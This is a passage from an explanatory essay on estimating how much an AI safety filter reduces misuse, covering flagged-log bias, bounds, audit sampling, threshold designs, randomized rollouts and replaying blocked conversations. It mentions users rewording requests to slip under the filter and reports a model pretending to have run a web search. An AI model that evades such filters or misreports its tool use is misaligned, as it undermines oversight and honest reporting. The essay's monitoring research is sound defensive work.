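Subset ignorability also fails here. It requires flagged attempts in the two arms to have the same chance of success without the filter. In the example, that chance is 93% for attempts flagged with the filter off and 51% for those flagged with it on.

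The timing argument is more useful for decisions that come after the flag. Suppose a reviewer reads a flagged conversation and decides whether to suspend the account. If the reviewer sees only the file, and the provider keeps that file, the user's intent can affect the decision only through material the analyst also has. The analyst could estimate how suspension affects later misuse by comparing suspended and unsuspended accounts with similar files, provided that reviewers decided some similar cases differently and the provider detected later misuse equally well in both groups. Equal detection is difficult when suspended users return under other names. Even if both conditions held, the comparison would estimate the effect of suspension, not of the filter.

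### How wide the range is

An analyst who accepts the sceptical argument can still calculate which effects are compatible with the log. The simplest method, associated with the economist Charles Manski, fills in the missing outcomes with the most extreme possible values. The resulting bounds are *sharp* if they exclude every value that the data and assumptions rule out.

Even if reviewers judged every flagged conversation correctly and the arms did not differ by chance, reviewers would know only how much of the flagged traffic was misuse. Anywhere from none to all of the unflagged conversations could also be misuse.

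| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged misuse | 2,700 | 100 |
| Unflagged conversations | 497,100 | 495,900 |
| Total misuse, no assumption | 2,700 to 499,800 | 100 to 496,000 |
| Total misuse if at most 0.2% of unflagged conversations are misuse | 2,700 to 3,694 | 100 to 1,092 |

The fewest cases the filter could have prevented is the lowest possible total with the filter off minus the highest possible total with it on. The most it could have prevented is the highest possible total with it off minus the lowest possible total with it on. With no assumptions, the effect could be anything from 493,300 cases of misuse caused to 499,700 prevented. Before looking at any data, the analyst knew that the effect lay between 500,000 caused and 500,000 prevented, so the log narrows the range by less than 1%.

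It is reasonable to assume some limit on misuse among unflagged conversations, since nobody believes that nearly all of them are misuse. If misuse makes up at most 0.2% of unflagged conversations in each arm, the filter prevented between 1,608 and 3,594 cases. This interval contains the true figure of 2,000. Every value in it is positive, so an analyst could report that the filter reduces misuse without knowing exactly by how much.

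The conclusion is only as reliable as the limits assumed for unflagged misuse with the filter on and off. The lower end of the interval depends on the limit with the filter on, and it reaches zero if that limit is 2,600 cases, or about 0.52% of the 495,900 unflagged conversations. Above that level, the log is compatible with a filter that increases misuse. The upper end depends on the limit with the filter off.

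A limit that is too strict gives a narrow interval that misses the true value. This happens with a limit of 0.1%, where the interval runs from 2,104 to 3,097, because the actual rate of unflagged misuse with the filter on is 0.18%. The analyst could not detect this error from the flagged log.

Enforcement pushes some users into disguising their requests, so undetected misuse rises from 300 cases with the filter off to 900 with it on. It would therefore also be wrong to assume that undetected misuse is no more common with the filter on. That assumption would remove the need for a percentage and imply that the filter prevented at least 2,600 cases. An analyst should be especially careful with assumptions about how the two arms compare, because changes in users' behaviour are part of the filter's effect.

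Bounds can still be enough to make a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies algorithms whose accuracy is observable only for some people, such as loan applicants who received a loan, and places no restriction on how those people were selected. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, its method can sometimes show that the existing algorithm is not on the frontier of best trade-offs between the two, whatever the missing outcomes are. The method can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes. A provider choosing whether to keep a filter could likewise act on an interval that lies entirely above zero.

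### Learning from the strictest officers

Some researchers try to infer the unrecorded group instead of bounding it. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, rely on some officers making many more arrests than others. A strict officer arrests people whom a lenient colleague would let go, so the strictest officers' records include more of the people at risk of arrest.

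Goncalves and colleagues studied 134,361 arrests in Chicago and Seattle. They estimated each officer's arrests per shift, adjusting for where and when the officer worked. Black civilians made up 56% of all arrestees but about 49% of those arrested by the strictest 1% of officers. The researchers take the lower figure as the Black share of *potential arrestees*, the people whom at least one officer would arrest.

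This doubles the estimated gap in force. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black civilians and about 2.85% of arrests of Black civilians, a gap of 0.55 percentage points. The two shares imply that non-Black potential arrestees were about 76% as likely to be arrested as Black ones. Multiplying the non-Black force rate by 0.76 puts both groups on the same scale and gives 1.75%, so the corrected gap is 1.1 points.

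The method requires two main assumptions. Officers on the same assignment must encounter the same pool of potential arrestees, and the strictest officer must be someone who would arrest anyone that any other officer would. Together, these assumptions limit how much the racial mix of arrests can differ between officers. Goncalves and colleagues tested those limits and could not reject them, though such a test can miss violations. With a more cautious estimate for the strictest officers, the gap still rose to about 0.77 points.

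The correction covers only people whom some officer would arrest. If all officers share a bias, the strictest officer's arrests will reflect it too. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of population. It would be 2.2 points if the calculation used the Black share of the two cities' residents, 28%, instead of the estimate for potential arrestees.

A related problem, which computer scientists call *selective labels*, arises when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A court finds out whether a defendant commits another crime on bail only if the judge grants bail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assignment of cases to different judges as an *instrument*, a source of variation that affects which outcomes are visible but is unrelated to the outcomes themselves.

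Each judge's record gives a worst-case interval for the share of all defendants who would reoffend. Random assignment gives the judges similar defendants, so the true share must lie where the intervals overlap. An exact answer requires a much stronger condition, roughly that the unrecorded traits that make judges disagree about a defendant are unrelated to whether that defendant would reoffend. Chen and colleagues think this condition is often implausible. In their tests on 10,459 home-loan records with simulated bank officers, classifiers trained on the intervals predicted repayment better than those trained on the exact formula, even in simulations where the stronger condition held.

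### What different filter versions would have to satisfy

A provider could run several versions of its system and use their differences in the same way. The versions would have to meet these conditions:

- **Random assignment.** Chance decides which version handles a conversation. Anthropic's successive filters don't qualify, because each new one replaced the last for everyone at about the same time.
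- **Different strictness.** Some versions flag more conversations than others.
- **Nested flags.** The strictest version flags everything that any other version would. This is automatic if all versions use the same risk score with different cutoffs, but a retrained classifier may miss things that the old one caught.
- **No effect on misuse.** The version changes only which conversations reviewers see.

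The last condition rules out the most obvious source of variation, the blocking threshold t. Lowering t puts more conversations in the log, but it also stops some misuse, so the amount of misuse to count differs between versions with different values of t. Blocking therefore differs from a judge's bail decision, which determines whether the court sees how a defendant would behave if released, because a block changes what the user obtains. The provider would need to keep t fixed and vary only the cutoff for sending conversations to review, without users being able to tell.

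Suppose it does this with the filter on. Per 500,000 conversations, the usual cutoff flags 4,100, of which 100 are misuse, and a stricter one flags 14,100, of which 400 are misuse. There must then be at least 400 cases, so if the earlier 0.2% limit still applies, the filter prevented at most 3,294 cases instead of 3,594. The lower end of the interval doesn't change. Without that limit, total misuse with the filter on could be anywhere from 400 to 486,300 cases, because 485,900 conversations remain unread even at the stricter cutoff. The method works better for judges who grant bail to most defendants, because few outcomes are then missing.

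The exact formula would greatly overestimate the misuse rate here. With two versions, it divides the extra misuse found by the extra conversations flagged, which gives 300 / 10,000, or 3%, while the true misuse rate with the filter on is 0.2%. The formula assumes that the extra flagged conversations are typical of all traffic, but the monitor flagged them because they looked suspicious.

Treating the strictest version as complete would err in the other direction. It would put total misuse at 400 instead of the true 1,000, because the other 600 cases score below every cutoff. Missing such cases matters less in the arrest study, since someone whom no officer would arrest cannot experience force during an arrest, whereas a user whom no monitor would flag can still obtain an exploit.

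### What a provider could still look up

The police comparison has another weakness, which favours the provider. When an officer lets someone pass, there is usually no record of the encounter. Knox and colleagues therefore propose using highway cameras to photograph a random sample of passing cars. Researchers would then use the licence plates to find out which drivers the police stopped, and so learn about the drivers they ignored.

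A provider doesn't need an equivalent of the camera, because its systems process every conversation and it chooses which ones to keep and review. The sceptic is right that no analysis can recover the missing outcomes for conversations it has already deleted, but the limit on unflagged misuse in stored conversations doesn't have to be a guess. In the two-arm example, the sign of the effect depends on whether the misuse rate among 495,900 particular conversations is above or below 0.52%, and someone with permission could estimate that rate by reading a random sample of them.

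## The case for changing the records: audit samples, thresholds and random assignment

The sceptic's range was wide because nobody had read the unflagged conversations. The adjustment and front-door formulas failed because the filter treated all high-scoring conversations alike. A provider can change both conditions by choosing which conversations reviewers read and, within limits, which ones the filter covers. On this view, changing the records is a better use of effort than arguing over which assumptions might make a flagged log sufficient.

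### Reading a sample of the unflagged traffic

To build an audit sample, the provider selects both flagged and unflagged conversations for review, with known probabilities. If every unflagged conversation has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, each one reviewed represents 100. If the chances differ, the analyst weights each conversation by the inverse of its chance, so one with a 1 in 500 chance represents 500.

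A random audit sample deals with the arrow from misuse (Y) to the flag (S). A random number generator picks which unflagged conversations to read, so what the user obtained doesn't affect the choice. The misuse rate in the sample therefore matches the rate among all unflagged conversations, apart from chance. The analyst then adds the flagged cases, which are already in the log.

In the two-arm example, a 1% audit gives these figures on average:

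| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations read | 4,971 | 4,959 |
| Missed successes found | 3 | 9 |
| Estimated missed successes | 300 | 900 |
| Flagged successes | 2,700 | 100 |
| Estimated total misuse | 3,000 | 1,000 |

These are the true totals, but a real sample would rarely contain exactly 3 and 9 cases. Counts this small typically vary by about their square root, here 1.7 and 3. Each sampled case stands for 100, so the standard error is about 170 for the unfiltered total, 300 for the filtered total and 350 for the difference between them. The provider would report that the filter prevented 2,000 cases, with a 95% interval from about 1,300 to 2,700.

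That settles the direction of the effect: the filter reduces misuse. Under the sceptic's bounds, the filter could increase misuse only if more than 0.52% of unflagged conversations in the filtered arm were misuse. The audit found nine cases in 4,959 conversations, or 0.18%, and a true rate above about 0.34% would be unlikely to produce so few. The size of the effect is less certain, since the interval still includes the estimate of 2,600 that an analyst would get from flagged successes alone. A 4% audit would halve the standard error, but reviewers would have to read nearly 40,000 conversations.

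Audits work much less well for the rarest harms. Suppose reviewers read 4,959 conversations and find no help with biological weapons. The usual 95% upper limit is then about 3 in 4,959, or 300 cases across the arm, which is too high to be reassuring. The audit also covers only text the provider stores and may read, so it excludes customers with zero-retention agreements.

### Drawing more of the risky conversations

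In the 1% audit, reviewers read almost 10,000 conversations to find 12 cases. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has a similar problem when it measures what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year and draws risky items more often. Each item gets a weight

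w = C^ν × (R^γ + ε),

where C is the number of times users saw the item that day and R is a risk score from the platform's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. An item's probability p on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Without the small positive number ε as a minimum, an item with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and no weighting could make up for its absence. Pinterest also assigns a typical score to new items that don't have one, so that they stay eligible.

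A language model then labels each drawn item against the written policy, with Y = 1 for a violation. The estimated share of views that went to violations is

Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p),

with both sums running over the drawn items. Dividing by p undoes the preference for risky items. For a safety filter, every conversation counts once, so C drops out.

The score affects only how often the system draws an item, not its label, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score in a test on simulated data, the confidence interval became 63% wider but the bias stayed below 0.3%. In production, weighting by score puts 6 to 11 times as many violations into a sample of the same size.

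Putting too much weight on the score makes the estimate less precise. When γ was raised from 1 to 4 in the simulation, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide. A few violations had low scores and were very unlikely to be drawn, and whenever one was drawn, it dominated the estimate.

A safety filter is more exposed to this problem than Pinterest is, because the misuse that gets past an enforcing filter tends to have low scores. Suppose 5% of the unflagged conversations in the filtered arm have medium scores and the rest have low ones. The provider still reads 4,959, but draws the medium scores at ten times the rate of the low ones. The benefit depends on where the 900 missed successes are:

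| Missed successes with medium scores | Standard error of the estimated 900 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 155 |
| 50% | 266 |
| 5% | 352 |

Sampling all unflagged conversations at the same rate gives a standard error of about 300 whatever the split. Weighting by score therefore halves the error if the score still picks out most of the misuse, but increases it if users have learned to keep their scores low. A provider doesn't know in advance which case applies, so it would be sensible to start with equal rates and add weighting once an audit has found some misuse to learn from.

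### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far the reviewers have made no errors. Let r be the share of real misuse that a reviewer recognises, and f the share of harmless conversations that the reviewer wrongly marks as misuse. If the true misuse rate is θ, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When misuse is rare, f matters far more than r. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true rate is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The measured rate is then 90% too high, because about half of the apparent violations are harmless.

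In the 1% audit, a false-positive rate of 0.1% adds about 5 false finds to each arm. Each counts for 100, so the estimated totals rise from 3,000 and 1,000 to about 3,500 and 1,500. The difference is still 2,000 because the errors cancel, but the filter now appears to cut misuse by 57% instead of the correct 67%. The false finds also raise the standard error of the difference from about 350 to 470.

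The errors cancel only if f is the same in both arms. An enforcing filter might change f, for instance if people reword harmless requests to avoid a block and end up sounding evasive. If f were 0.2% with the filter on, that arm would have 10 false finds instead of 5, and the estimated effect would fall to 1,500. If the arms differ in size, they need to be compared by misuse rate, because equal error rates don't cancel in the raw counts.

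An analyst who knows r and f can remove the bias with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

With the filter on, 14 of 4,959 conversations are apparent cases, a measured rate of 0.28%. If r is 1 and f is 0.1%, the correction gives the expected 0.18%, or about 900 missed successes.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of r and f. Pinterest estimates them by sending a random part of the same sample to human reviewers. Test cases assembled for convenience could give the wrong rates, because they may include a larger share of easy cases than real traffic does. Estimating a small f also takes many harmless conversations. If experts check 10,000 of them and find that the reviewer wrongly marked 10, the estimate of f is 0.1%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. That margin amounts to roughly 160 cases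 per arm.

In an audit of this size, it is easier for experts to reread all of the apparent cases, about 22 across the two arms, and discard the false ones.

Rereading the cases the reviewer found does not reveal the misuse the reviewer missed. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the missed successes with the filter off but only 50% with it on, the estimated totals are 2,970 and 550, and the filter appears to have prevented 2,420 cases. Such a gap is likely if the reviewer is a model that tends to miss the same kinds of misuse as the filter. Finding the overlooked cases would require rereading the thousands of conversations the reviewer cleared.

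### Why each arm needs its own audit

Auditing every arm of every experiment is expensive, even when a language model does the reading. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Pinterest uses for about 100 experiments a day. Pinterest uses its labelled sample of all traffic to estimate how often items at each risk-score level belong to a category. It then infers the rate in each arm of an experiment from that arm's mix of scores, without labelling anything new.

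Xu and colleagues checked the method on an experiment that resembles a test of a safety filter. One group of users had Pinterest's normal settings. For a second group, Pinterest also removed items that scored at least 0.70 for one content category, and for a third group, items that scored at least 0.10 for another. The paper doesn't name the categories, and they may cover harmless content.

| | Fall according to labelled samples from each arm | Fall according to scores |
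|---|---|---|
| First category | 19% | 27% |
| Second category | 24% | 36% |

Both methods indicate that the extra filtering worked, but the score-based estimates of its effect are about 50% larger than the label-based ones. This is a risk when the filter acts on the same score used to measure its effect. The score-based method assumes that items with a given score are equally likely to belong to the category in every arm, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail between some segments of traffic.

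Pooling the two arms' audits would fail for a safety filter whenever users disguise their requests. In the two-arm example, misuse makes up 0.06% of unflagged conversations with the filter off and 0.18% with it on. Pooling the audits gives 0.12%, or about 600 missed successes per arm. The estimated totals become 3,300 with the filter off and 700 with it on. The difference is 2,600, the same as for flagged successes alone, so the pooled audit would not have corrected the estimate.

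### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

An audit corrects the selection of conversations, but if the filter is always on, it can't show what would have happened without the filter. One way to get a comparison is to look at conversations just above and just below the filter's threshold. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) states the principle behind this method, called regression discontinuity. If the average outcome jumps where treatment begins, the size of the jump is the effect of treatment on the cases at that point.

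The closest large application to a safety filter comes from social media. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments by 1.3 million American users from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they changed their display settings. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the users who wrote them.

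The study asked how this affected what people posted afterwards, which is the third of the questions about a filter. Let R be the score, B the deletion, L the user's later rule-breaking and U everything unrecorded, such as the user's temper and whether anyone reported the comment. The graph is

U → R → B → L, with U → B and U → L.

The graph has an arrow from U to B because the score did not fully determine deletion. Facebook could delete a comment below the threshold after a user reported it, and other systems could exempt a comment above it. The design is therefore *fuzzy*, meaning that crossing the threshold sharply raises the probability of deletion, but not from 0 to 1.

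Intent and temper affect the score in general. They should hardly affect whether a comment lands a hair above the threshold or a hair below it, so in that narrow region an analyst can drop the arrow from U to R. Crossing the threshold then works like a coin toss that influences later behaviour only through deletion. The estimate is a ratio:

effect at t = (average L just above t − average L just below t) / (share deleted just above t − share deleted just below t).

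The denominator corrects for comments whose treatment doesn't change at the threshold. If deletion rose only from 10% to 60%, the jump in later behaviour would reflect half of the comments, and dividing by 0.5 would double it. The result applies to comments that Facebook would delete above the threshold but not below it.

Too few comments fall exactly at the threshold, so the researchers took each user's first comment within five percentage points of it and gave the closest ones more weight. A wider range would have provided more data, but the comments would have been less similar.

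Deletion reduced later rule-breaking. Over the next seven days, first offenders had 0.117 fewer comments hidden or deleted than they otherwise would have, with a 95% interval from 0.084 to 0.151. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so deletion roughly halved the number. The reduction persisted after 28 days, at 0.19. Users also posted 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, against an average of 13, but the drop had largely faded by the fourth week.

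Hiding a comment had almost no effect. The estimate for first offenders was 0.007 more interventions in seven days, with an interval from a fall of 0.011 to a rise of 0.026. That analysis included more than 700,000 users, so a lack of data does not explain the result. Deletion may have had more effect because it came with a warning. But hiding also began at a lower score, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it might have a stronger effect at a different threshold. The effect of deletion may also be larger than estimated, because the comments just below its threshold were already hidden.

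The researchers repeated the analysis on users' behaviour before the comment, when no effect was possible, and found none. They also looked for an unusual number of comments just below the threshold, which would suggest that people were adjusting their wording to escape deletion, and found no sign of it. However, the outcome counts only rule-breaking that Facebook acted on, so someone who learned to phrase threats more carefully would look like someone who had stopped.

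### What a threshold can show about a safety filter

A provider could run the same analysis on its filter, but the result would apply only to conversations at the threshold t. This limit matters more than it did on Facebook, because a wide safety margin puts t among requests that are probably harmless. Suppose only 0.5% of conversations at t would end in misuse without a block. Blocking them could then reduce misuse by at most half a percentage point. In the earlier example with high and low risk scores, blocking cut misuse among high-scoring conversations by 20 points on average. An analyst who took the half point as typical of all blocks would underestimate their effect by a factor of 40.

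The analysis also needs records from both sides of t. Facebook had every comment, whether or not the classifier acted on it. A flagged log has the blocked conversations just above t but few of those just below, because most of those passed unflagged. The provider would have to keep conversations with scores near t and have reviewers read a random sample from each side. If misuse is 0.5% just below t and 0.1% just above it, reviewers would have to read about 6,000 conversations on each side to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

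Manipulation is a bigger concern for a chat filter than in the study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who did not find it credible that users knew their scores. Fable 5 users can reword a blocked request until it passes, so requests from persistent people will collect just below t. The analyst should therefore use the score of each user's first attempt, before they could have learned anything from a block.

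The fuzzy version is useful for a two-stage filter, where adjusting for the probe score alone left the comparison confounded. Suppose all conversations with a probe score above a fixed cutoff go to the second classifier, which blocks 20% of those just above the cutoff. Misuse falls from 0.50% just below the cutoff to 0.42% just above it. Dividing this drop of 0.08 percentage points by 0.2 gives 0.4 percentage points, which is how much blocking reduces misuse among the conversations near the cutoff that the second classifier would block. The analyst doesn't need to know why the classifier chose those conversations.

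### Letting chance decide who is filtered

A provider can learn about conversations far above the threshold only by treating some of them differently. Stripe, a payments company, faces the same problem with fraud, because it blocks suspicious payments and so can't find out whether the cardholder would have disputed them. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains that adding a little randomness to these decisions lets the company measure how good the model is and collect data for training the next one.

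A provider could randomize in several ways. The table lists the drawbacks of each for a million conversations, with misuse in 0.6% of unfiltered conversations and 0.2% of filtered ones, as in the two-arm example. The figures for the band are based on 10,000 conversations, with misuse in 0.5% if they pass and 0.1% if the filter blocks them.

| Design | Extra misuse | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
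| Withhold the filter from half of conversations | 2,000 cases | The whole filter |
| Withhold it from 1% of conversations | 40 cases | The whole filter, less precisely |
| Block a random half of conversations in a band just above the threshold | 20 cases | Blocks within the band |
| Introduce a new filter to groups in random order | None, if the groups had to wait anyway | The change from the old filter to the new one |

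Withholding the filter answers the broadest question, and a small unfiltered group can be enough. If reviewers read all 10,000 conversations in a 1% unfiltered group and a random 10,000 from the rest, they would find a difference of 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.17 points.

If random assignment applies to each conversation, a user whom the filter blocks can start another one. With 1% of conversations unfiltered, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one without the filter. The retries also distort the comparison, because some of the misuse that blocked users go on to commit will count against the unfiltered group. Assigning whole accounts avoids both problems as long as people don't open new accounts to get a different result.

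Even if the experiment randomly assigned whole accounts, it would miss deterrence, because people who stay away don't know which group they would have been in. Measuring deterrence would require groups, such as countries, that are separate enough for news about the filter to differ between them.

**Varying the threshold** is a milder form of experiment. What statisticians call a tie-breaker design treats everyone above an upper limit and nobody below a lower one, and uses a coin toss to decide for those in between. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, mention a Nebraska study of student aid in which the top applicants received aid, the bottom ones did not, and a lottery decided for the middle group. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) presents the method as a compromise between statistical and ethical aims.

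Owen and Varian calculate what the compromise costs. In their basic model, half of the subjects receive treatment and the outcome follows one straight line with treatment and another without it. If a fraction Δ of subjects is subject to the lottery, the design is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as a plain threshold. Randomising everyone makes it 4 times as efficient, so a full trial needs only a quarter of the data. Randomising the middle half makes it 2.3 times as efficient, but randomising the middle tenth gains only 6%.

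The gain from a narrow band is small in this model because the estimate still depends mostly on the lines. A provider would value the band because it allows a direct comparison of blocked and unblocked conversations that doesn't rely on the shape of any line. With the numbers in the table, 25 of 5,000 unblocked conversations would end in misuse, compared with 5 of 5,000 blocked ones, a difference of 0.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.2.

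The provider could also place the band just below the threshold and block some requests that would normally pass. This would inconvenience some people with harmless requests but wouldn't increase misuse. Pinterest's filtering experiment worked this way, with every group keeping the normal settings and some getting additional filtering. Neither band would provide much evidence about the most dangerous requests, because the filter would still block all of them.

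In **a staggered rollout**, the provider gives the new filter to groups of customers at different times, in random order. Groups that have the filter can then be compared with groups still waiting for it on the same dates. A price change or a wave of press coverage affects both, so it isn't mistaken for an effect of the filter.

The order of a staggered rollout must be random. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored it first on its own products and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as soon as possible. But companies that use cloud platforms differ from people who use the Claude app. The model also came back with its new filter, so customers still waiting had neither the model nor the filter.

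The number of groups limits the precision of the estimate. If a provider assigns ten countries at random, it has only ten units to compare, even if they contain millions of conversations. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the filter, and determined users may not have learned to evade it by then.

### Is it acceptable to leave people unprotected?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons for not randomising moderation on Facebook. Content that the platform leaves up may harm other people, and malicious users could exploit the experiment to post more of it. Both reasons apply to a safety filter, and the harm can be much greater. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

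Experiments in lending raise a similar issue. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) examines lenders that never learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. Lenders could find out by approving a few of them at random, but this could leave people with debts they can't pay, and it treats identical applicants differently. Unlike a loan applicant, who can turn the loan down, the victim of a cyberattack has no say in whether the attacker's account was in the unfiltered group.

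The paper's other remedy is to tell rejected applicants what they could change to gain approval, but doing this for a safety filter would show users how to evade it.

Defenders of experiments can reply that not knowing also does harm. In one of the paper's simulations, a lending model scored 0.799 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested only on the people it had approved, but its true score was 0.679. A provider that never checks the requests it blocks could be similarly overconfident, and rely on a filter that mostly stops legitimate users such as students and nurses. This is a good argument for learning more, but it doesn't show that withholding the filter is the right way to do it.

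Whether to leave a random group of conversations unfiltered should depend on how severe the harm is. For frequent misuse with limited consequences, 40 extra cases might be acceptable in exchange for knowing whether a filter works, as a small amount of additional fraud is for Stripe. Extra cases would not be acceptable for biological weapons, and the experiment would be useless anyway. If one unfiltered conversation in a million led to serious help with a weapon, a 1% group drawn from a million conversations would most likely contain no such case, so the provider would have accepted a small risk of catastrophe without learning whether the filter prevents it.

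Some experiments can keep every user protected. A provider could block every dangerous request but randomly choose whether the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, then compare what the two groups do over the following month. The Facebook results suggest that the form of the intervention may matter, since deletion with a warning changed behaviour and hiding did not. This experiment would help answer the question about later conduct, though it would not measure the filter's total effect.

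No published experiment or threshold study appears to have measured how a chat model's filter affects misuse. The nearest work concerns the downside of refusals for users. *RAW* (2026) explains that experiments on refusal policies are rare because a company would have to deliberately comply with risky requests it would normally refuse. Outsiders also cannot run them on a competitor's model or a retired one. *RAW* instead uses existing logs to estimate the effect of refusals for conversations in the risky range that moderation affects. It still recommends an experiment, where possible, to learn about users as a whole.

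The ethical objection hardly applies to some changes. Suppose Anthropic had given August's narrower biology filter to a random half of accounts two weeks before the rest. No account would have had weaker protection than Anthropic was about to give everyone, and the other half would have had unnecessary fallbacks for two more weeks. Auditors could then have checked both groups for misuse that the wider filter had been stopping.

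## The case for replayed conversations and staged tests

An experiment that withholds the filter shows what users would have obtained without it, but lets some of them obtain forbidden help. A chat model allows a safer comparison. The provider can rerun a blocked request on its own computers with the filter off and send the answer to a grader, instead of the user, to check for forbidden help. A court can't try both bail and detention on the same defendant, and a hospital can't rerun a patient's illness without the treatment. On this view, the provider can generate the unfiltered half of the comparison for any conversation whose text it still has.

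### Rerunning a blocked request

A replay has four steps:

1. Take all blocked conversations, or a random sample, and cut each one off just before the model's reply.
2. Restore everything the model would have read, including files, search results and stored memory.
3. Run the same model on this text without the filter, several times, because its answers vary.
4. Grade these answers and the response the user actually received against the same policy.

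Let x be the text and let A be 1 if the next response contains forbidden help. The replay estimates the average, over blocked texts, of

P(A = 1 | do(B = 1), x) − P(A = 1 | do(B = 0), x).

Replaying a conversation with and without the block avoids both problems that made the adjustment formula fail for blocks. Intent (U) can affect the next answer only through the text, because the model has no other access to it, so holding the text (x) fixed removes the confounding. Overlap holds because the analyst chooses whether to block and can give every request both treatments.

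Replay would resolve the earlier example of 1,000 blocked conversations, where the log looked the same whether the users wanted weapons or were students and nurses. If 300 of the requests produce forbidden help when rerun, and the users originally got refusals, the blocks stopped 300 harmful answers. If none do, the blocks stopped no harmful answers at that point in the conversation.

But this is the effect on the next response to a fixed prompt, not on users. In the invented month described at the start, replaying the blocked conversations would correctly show that the blocks prevented 70 cases of misuse. It would miss the 25 users who reworded their requests and succeeded, because users can't try again in a replay.

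Long tasks are also difficult. If a block comes after many turns of work on an exploit, one more reply might not be enough to finish the exploit. A second model could play the user and continue the conversation, but the result would depend on how well that model imitated an attacker.

### Testing many thresholds on the same answers

The closest published test of a filter by this method appears to be a small one in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026). The researchers collected a small language model's unfiltered answers to 970 benchmark prompts, 720 labelled harmful and 250 harmless, and had a separate model, Jev, score each prompt for harmfulness. They could then use the saved answers and scores to work out what any threshold would have let through, without running the system again.

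| | No filter | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that got an answer | 73.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Harmless prompts that got no answer | 1.2% | 10.8% | 4.0% |

Because every prompt has an unfiltered answer, there is no need to extrapolate above the threshold, as there is with a live filter's log.

However, these percentages don't show how much misuse the filter would stop in practice. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, but when one of them read 40 of the unfiltered answers, only 34 were harmful. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter let through 0.4% of the prompts from one harmful set and 7.5% from the other. Neither set was a sample of what people ask a deployed model.

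### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Replaying real conversations solves the problem of unrepresentative prompts. In a study OpenAI announced in June 2026, its researchers tested replay on a large scale, but they replaced the model, not the filter. The study therefore measures how well replay predicts what happens in real traffic, not the effect of any filter.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) started with conversations between users and one GPT-5-series model. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the next model in the series write the reply. Grader models then checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. After each release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could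 compare their predictions with the outcomes. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The main alternative was a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused failures in earlier models. Of the 13 categories that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%) and the selected prompts for 7 (54%).

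Predicting the size of each rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

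Overall, the simulation also did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely moved, which favours a forecast of no change. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

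For a filter, a forecast of "no change" assumes that the filter does nothing. If a filter has a large effect, testing it should resemble the cases in which the simulation did well. That is only an analogy, though, and an error like the one for calculator hacking would far exceed the effect of most filters.

To locate such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the artificial setting and not from a change of model or users. The setting caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A provider could check a filter the same way by replaying conversations that passed and comparing the misuse rates in the new and original answers. If the rates differ, the replays of blocked conversations are probably wrong too.

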